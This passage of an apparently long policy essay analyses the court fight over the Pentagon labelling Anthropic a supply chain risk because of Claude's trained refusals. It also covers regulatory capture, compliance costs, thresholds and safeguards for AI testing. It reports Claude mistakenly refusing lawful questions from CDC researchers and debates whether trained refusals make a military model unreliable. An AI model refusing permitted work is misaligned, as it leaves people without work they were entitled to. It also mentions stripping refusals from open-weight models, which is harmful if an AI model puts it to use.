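| Bad motive needed | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down by the California court | Designation upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

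Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under the 2018 law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

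The majority relied on two incidents that Lin had found unconvincing. In the first, Claude refused questions from government researchers. Lin noted that they worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and used the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The second concerned a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government's evidence showed that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms. Lin found only that an unnamed executive, in a remark to another vendor, had questioned Claude's use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

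The courts disagreed about free speech, and the difference between the statutes cannot explain why. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract, which gives the D.C. Circuit's finding some support. Lin's finding has support too, because Michael's memo cites Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason and the dispute was already in the news when Hegseth made his threat.

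Katsas's concern about reliability is reasonable. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon's tests could miss a rare refusal. The same concern applies to every supplier, however. OpenAI's safety software can also block a request. On the majority's reading, almost any company that builds refusals into its model could be a supply chain risk, so the secretary would have wide discretion over which ones to exclude. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being given that label.

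The 2018 law requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is available. But according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted Hegseth's finding and treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the law's advance procedures as harmless. These limits will do little to restrain a secretary if courts apply them this leniently.

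On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is known as of early December.

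For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's other business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government would probably appeal her ruling, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in that case.

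### The government's case

The argument against Anthropic's restrictions has four premises:

1. Elected leaders, and officials who answer to them, should decide how the state uses force.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes over part of that decision.
3. Citizens cannot vote the supplier's directors out.
4. The supplier might enforce its restriction in wartime, by withdrawing its product or training the next version to refuse.

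The military should therefore not depend on such a supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

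The second premise depends on what else the military can buy. If four companies sell similar models and one refuses to support autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can use the other three. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, which undercuts his claim that the company was seizing a "veto power". If all four refused, or if the only one with a good enough model did, private directors would be deciding whether the country could have a particular weapon.

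Michael's best evidence of a veto is a meeting on 4 December 2025. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Lin saw this as an offer to make the restrictions more flexible. Both descriptions can be accurate, but an exception that requires a phone call is of little use to a crew that has one minute to respond to an incoming missile.

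The danger of withdrawal is real but easier to manage. Even after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Suddenly losing it could have disrupted those operations. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with an orderly transition, and Trump's order allowed six months for one. A contract could guarantee that period and let the military keep running its installed version throughout.

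### The supplier's case

Anthropic's position has three premises:

1. A company may choose what it sells and on what terms.
2. The developer knows how its model fails, and Claude is not reliable enough to decide whom to kill.
3. The law does not yet deal with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On this view, the company may refuse both uses until the technology and the law improve. Some free-market groups agreed with the first premise. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) argued in a brief for Anthropic that the government was imposing conditions outside the relevant contracts and threatening the free market.

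The premise about reliability supports a temporary limit on autonomous weapons. It doesn't establish who should judge when the model is ready, because the Pentagon knows battlefield conditions better than Anthropic does and can run its own trials. The premise supports the surveillance limit only weakly. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more than its user intended, but a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, and so more dangerous to liberty.

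The main argument for the surveillance limit is therefore the gap in the law. That gap is a reason for someone to write a rule, but not necessarily for a private company to do it. The best reply is that a company's restriction leaves Congress free to write a different rule, while an any-lawful-use clause lets the executive decide alone until Congress acts.

Officials have also described Anthropic's restrictions as broader than they were. Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that the company forbade using its software for weapons development. According to RedState, Anthropic had allowed that use but prohibited use for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

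### Reversing the facts

Suppose a drone-software company believes that human supervision causes armies to lose battles, so it sells only to armies that promise to drop the checks in the Pentagon's directive. Freedom of contract protects this offer as much as it protects Anthropic's, but few people would want the Pentagon to accept it. Most would say that officials answerable to voters should set those checks, which is the government's first premise.

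So anyone who supports Anthropic only because its limits seem wise needs another reason to let companies set limits. One possible reason is that Anthropic withholds its own product for certain tasks, while the drone company wants the state to give up a safeguard. Withholding a product is usually less dangerous, though people could still die if the product would have stopped an attack.

Suppose a president orders the military to use a model to list journalists for arrest. An any-lawful-use clause does not cover an illegal order, and the government's case does not oblige the supplier to help with one. But the president's lawyers may declare the order lawful, and secrecy may prevent any judge from reviewing it. The supplier may never find out about the order. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude.

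Training a model to refuse such requests would work even if nobody at the company knew about them. Soldiers likewise have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. However, under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, that training could count as manipulation, whatever the developer's motive. The model would also sometimes refuse lawful requests by mistake, as Claude did at the health agency. These mistakes are a good reason to let the military test a model's refusals before relying on it, but a much weaker reason to demand a model that never refuses.

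### Declining, compelling and punishing

The dispute mixed up three powers that need different justifications.

| Power | What officials did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | Ordered Claude out of Pentagon systems within 180 days | Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers |
| Compelling supply | Threatened to use the Defense Production Act | Nothing, because officials never used it |
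| Punishing a refusal | Banned Anthropic across the government and told contractors to cut all ties | Unlawful, according to the California court |

The designation under the 2018 law falls between declining to buy Claude and punishing its supplier. It stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but lets them use it elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit saw the designation as a way to keep an unreliable product out of military systems. Barring a subcontractor from putting Claude into a missile's software is a natural extension of not buying Claude. The case for barring a contractor from using it to draft a routine report is much weaker.

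The government needs little justification to decline to buy from Anthropic. Its four premises support that choice, and Amodei said he would respect it. The premises do not support punishing the company, because Anthropic has no say over military operations once the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Punishing it further does not protect soldiers, though it may frighten the next supplier that considers refusing.

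The penalty was also potentially much larger than the contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, so refusing the Pentagon's terms could have cost the company more than ten times what accepting them would have earned. A government that buys too little to win a term by bargaining could win it with a penalty this large, and suppliers could no longer safely refuse. The revenue forecast was Anthropic's own, made before the injunction limited the damage, and the company's total revenue kept growing very quickly.

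Compelling supply is the most intrusive of the three powers because it forces an unwilling company to sell. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Lin mentioned Hegseth's threat to compel supply only as evidence of his motives, because a government that thought Anthropic might sabotage its systems would be unlikely to force the company to be its supplier.

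It is unclear whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its use policy was a regular term, and that it did not sell a Claude without trained refusals. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same Claude Gov it already had, with two sentences removed from the contract. That order would be much easier to defend than one requiring engineers to retrain a model. Commerce can also override the usual grounds for rejection.

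The government could more easily justify compelling a company that had the only model able to stop an attack already under way. Anthropic's case was far from that, since the Pentagon had other suppliers and was asking for open-ended permission without a particular emergency.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

Legislation would answer the main complaint on each side. Elected representatives would set the limits, as the government argues they should, and the law would fill the gap that worries Anthropic. It would also bind every supplier and every administration, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by switching companies. The Senate's proposed rules on autonomous weapons would settle part of the dispute. On surveillance, Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine purchased records about an American.

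Such a law is hard to enforce when much of the use is classified. People can usually challenge surveillance in court only if they can show that it affects them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Officials can also stretch the meaning of a statute in secret, as the phone-records programme showed. Congress's intelligence and armed services committees can ask to see classified programmes, but their members cannot discuss them openly, and most voters will never know whether officials kept to the limits.

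Congress could reduce these problems without disclosing secrets. It could require military AI systems to record each use and have an inspector general with the right clearances review a random sample of the records. If one use in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. This works only if the records are complete and the inspector can recognise a violation. Congress could also require the Pentagon to give the committees any legal opinion that interprets a limit, and could protect suppliers' cleared staff who report a suspected violation.

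A law will take time, and the Pentagon will keep signing contracts in the meantime. Those contracts could include narrower restrictions than the ones the Pentagon and its suppliers fought over. For example, they could name the databases that a model may not search for information about Americans, and the tests it must pass before it controls a weapon. They could also set how long the supplier must keep supporting the system if either side ends the contract.

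## Regulatory capture, barriers to entry and political misuse

Most of the government roles described so far give officials some power over AI companies. A California court found that the administration had used such power to punish Anthropic for its speech. Political misuse, in which officials use their discretion to reward friends or punish critics, is one reason to fear public involvement in AI. Another is regulatory capture, in which firms steer their regulator to their own advantage. Rules can also create barriers to entry (costs that keep new competitors out of a market), even when nobody has steered the regulator. These problems can occur separately, and a safeguard against one can make another worse.

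### How firms capture a regulator

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. One of his examples was the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year but were worth only $2.5 billion to the industry. The loss came to about $25 for each American, too little to fight over. If 200 companies had shared the gain equally, each would have made $12.5 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying. Small groups are also easier to organise, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

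Industries often prefer restrictions on new competitors to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that want a share. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that interest groups affected the rules, but weaker evidence that one industry controlled them, since farmers also influenced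 the limits and good roads are a sound public reason to allow heavier trucks. A ProMarket essay praised the article but said that Stigler "overclaims".

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is easier in AI because the technology changes rapidly, companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Officials who realise how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that many other interest groups would try to sway a central AI regulator. That history is somewhat reassuring, but a company that isn't trying to keep out competitors can still capture a regulator to get gentler treatment for itself.

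### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, but it lets approved manufacturers use their own staff to check designs on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

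The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, blamed regulatory capture. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic", while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its FAA representatives, 39% of respondents reported feeling "undue pressure". FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on some safety questions.

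The FAA could also have failed through ignorance, without favouring anyone. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. But the inspector general also found that the arrangement did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The wider safety record was good, with US airline deaths per 100 million passengers falling by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee.

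The FAA's dependence on Boeing for knowledge is the part of this history most relevant to frontier AI. CAISI relies on developers for access to their models and details of their safeguards, and a private verifier that a developer chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient. The MAX was also a new version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that the agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft. Connecting an already tested model to new tools creates much the same problem.

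The comparison is weaker on how failures come to light. Airliner crashes are public, and investigators can usually trace their causes, so the MAX's certification came under scrutiny within two years of the plane's first commercial flights. A captured AI tester might give false reassurance for years before anyone noticed.

### What a fixed cost does to small firms

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is half the annual revenue of a firm with $10 million in sales, but only 0.05% for a firm with $10 billion. If both had a 20% profit margin before the rule, the small firm goes from earning $2 million a year to losing $3 million, while the large firm's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.995 billion.

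The large firm might even profit from the rule. If three such small rivals closed and the large firm took over their $30 million of sales at the same profit margin, it would earn an extra $6 million, more than the rule costs it. Large firms can therefore have a financial reason to support a rule even if it does improve safety.

The economist Sam Peltzman gave examples of rules that burden small firms more than large ones (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 tightened banking rules and led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman's version of the theory is milder than Stigler's because he accepts that a rule can reduce competition and still do more good than harm.

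### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applied to small app developers as well as to Google. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

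The apps that were never released probably mattered more than those that left, which had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which ones would succeed. The researchers estimated that the benefit to consumers would eventually fall by 32%, not counting the value of better privacy. Privacy improved a little, as the share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from roughly 50% to 44%, though it had already been falling.

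Janßen and colleagues had no control group because the law affected apps worldwide. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) blamed Google, which was removing old and low-quality apps at the time. They noted that the Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day about two months before the law took effect, and that Apple's store had no similar drop.

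The Oxford researchers are probably right that the study overstates how many apps left because of the law. The decline in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Janßen and colleagues found that it happened at Apple too. But the decline began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the app market had matured.

These results are more relevant to rules that cover every AI product than to rules for frontier models. Anyone with a laptop can write an app, so even a modest legal bill may deter a developer. For a company spending $100 million on computing to train a frontier model, $5 million for compliance would add only 5%. The study counted apps and did not compare firms by size, so it does not show that small firms suffered most. Its most worrying finding for AI is that success is hard to predict, because a rule that discourages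 many weak start-ups may also discourage the one that would have challenged the leaders.

### What thresholds change and what they miss

A threshold can remove most of the burden on small firms. If the $5 million rule applied only above $500 million in revenue, the $10 million firm would pay nothing and a firm just over the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue. If the threshold were $50 million, a firm just over it would pay 10%, so a firm just below it might put off growing to avoid the cost. A higher threshold does less damage to competition, but it also exempts more developers.

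Revenue is a poor guide to danger because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. Computing power is a better but incomplete guide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends focusing on industrial-scale computing, which would spare small developers, but acknowledges that computing power alone does not determine what a model can do. The table applies three possible triggers to four invented developers.

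| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Training above 10^26 operations | Dangerous ability found in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a harmless chatbot | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, after a test |
| Start-up with a small model that is excellent at hacking | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Charity that publishes the weights of a very large model | Exempt | Covered | Covered if the model is dangerous |
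| Bank that trains a small fraud detector | Covered | Exempt | Exempt, after a test |

Open-weight releases cause problems for all three triggers. A rule can require the original developer to test the model before publishing it, but anyone can then remove its refusals or train it to be better at something dangerous. Most people who do so will fall far below a revenue or computing threshold. A capability test would cover them in principle, but officials would have to know that the modified model existed.

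Testing models directly for danger is the most accurate approach, but it costs money. If screening cost $200,000, a firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 2% of that revenue to learn that it was exempt. The government could pay instead. A sensible policy would combine routine duties above a computing threshold with a power to test smaller models at public expense when there is published evidence of danger. But that power would also let officials choose which small firms to investigate.

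### The critics of 2026

Officials who control a model's release can extract concessions from its developer without ever blocking it. For example, if a developer lost $20 million for each day its model was delayed, a 30-day hold would cost $600 million. Even a one-in-five chance of that hold would have an expected cost of $120 million, so the developer would do better to accept a demand that cost $100 million. The public might never learn of the demand. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a powerful regulator could make companies cooperate with intelligence services or build secret access into their models, and could use safety reporting as a cover for surveillance of what the models can do.

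In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published by the James Madison Institute, Turner Loesel (2026) argued that government checkpoints expand if nobody restrains them. He cited China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. By his account, officials designed the scheme as a light requirement but later withheld approval until models conformed to "core socialist values". He feared that an American reviewer might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagreed with federal policy. He still supported voluntary testing by CAISI.

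China's experience shows how a checkpoint can expand, but it is weak evidence about the United States, which has independent courts and competitive elections. American history is more mixed. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines for decades, but Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and later abolished the board. The government also gradually handed more of its aircraft certification checks to manufacturers, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of that.

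David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was more concerned about delay. He warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency ran it, Hindustan Times reported. Sacks had recently left his job as White House AI adviser for a seat on a presidential science council, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The severity of this delay would depend on the length of the review and the number of testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews. If CAISI's staff of roughly 30 did all the work, they could assign five people to each model in the first case and 15 in the second. Sacks's warning is therefore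 a good argument against long reviews by a small agency, but a much weaker one against short reviews with enough staff.

### Phone calls and public procedures

Sacks also exerted informal influence. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. Sacks called him on the morning of the signing, and the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without the order, officials would still get access to models, but through informal channels and on terms that varied from case to case. They accepted that a 90-day wait was a real drawback, and that officials who help choose early users can favor some companies over others.

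Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June. Ten days later, a warning from Amazon's chief executive prompted the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's models. Within about three weeks, one well-connected person had delayed a public process and another had helped trigger a shutdown, and neither had to publish evidence or answer opponents first.

Most companies have no such access. Industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House for clearer rules because it might respond with export controls, according to The Next Web (2026). A trade group representing leading AI companies wanted a formal process instead. The Center for American Progress described how officials could help a president's allies by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

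In May, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute opposed licensing in the Washington Examiner, arguing that existing voluntary tests were enough. By July, he thought the administration's informal methods might be worse than an agency that approved models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*). He disliked such agencies, but at least they have to give reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits that Congress sets. He also wrote that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The June shutdown does not support that claim, because Anthropic had taken part in the tests.

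Public procedure is a strong safeguard against favouritism but a weaker one against capture. It makes favours easier to notice and challenge, but it does little to help an agency that gets all its information from the industry. The airlines in Stigler's example benefited from a formal licensing board, and Boeing followed the established process. Public procedure also fails if officials can bypass it, as Commerce did with its export controls.

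### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Main protection | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Against political misuse | Developers can aim just below the line |
| Appeal rights | Against political misuse | Final decisions take longer, and judges may need secret evidence |
| Expiry dates | Against powers that expand or outlive their purpose | Officials must spend time on renewal, and useful rules may lapse |
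| Separate standard-setter and judge | Against capture and political misuse | Two bodies have to coordinate and share secrets |
| Inspectors general | Against capture and political misuse | Little delay, but more people see secrets |
| Several testers | Against capture and biased results | Repeated tests take time, and more people handle sensitive models |

Most of these safeguards do little to lower barriers to entry, and some raise them. A start-up may run out of money before it wins an appeal that a large company could easily afford. With several testers, a company also has several sets of questions to answer. Published criteria are an exception because a start-up can read them without hiring a lobbyist. Thresholds and publicly funded tests are better remedies for the remaining barriers.

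An appeal need not delay an emergency restriction, which can stay in force while a judge considers it. The judge then needs a deadline, because the developer loses money every day the restriction lasts.

An expiry date would have made Congress reconsider the Civil Aeronautics Board long before 1978. But by Olson's reasoning, the regulated industry is the group most likely to lobby at each renewal. Expiry dates therefore work better against powers that officials abuse than against rules that benefit the industry.

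The NSA currently both sets the threshold for hacking tests and decides which models cross it. If NIST set the threshold and the NSA only judged models against it, an official who wanted to punish a company could not simply change the threshold so that its model crossed it. This protection is limited while both agencies answer to the same president, so Congress would need to give at least one of them some independence.

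Inspectors general can keep returning to a problem after public attention fades. The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to deal with claims of undue pressure at Boeing. FAA managers had started a request to expand Boeing's delegated work without knowing that such claims were under investigation. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and often do so after the harm has occurred. They also need officials to cooperate, and a Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee inquiry concluded that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. A president can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

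The FAA has recently tried a version of the last safeguard. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks in certifying some new planes as individually safe to fly. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates, and let Boeing resume issuing them all. This was a simple way to check a delegate's work, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The trial also covered only the production of each plane, not the design, which is where the MAX went wrong.

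CAISI could retest a random sample of the models that private verifiers had assessed, without telling the verifiers in advance which ones. Companies release too few frontier models for these retests to quickly reveal that a verifier is slightly lenient. But if CAISI easily broke safeguards that a verifier had just approved, that single retest would raise serious doubts about the verifier.
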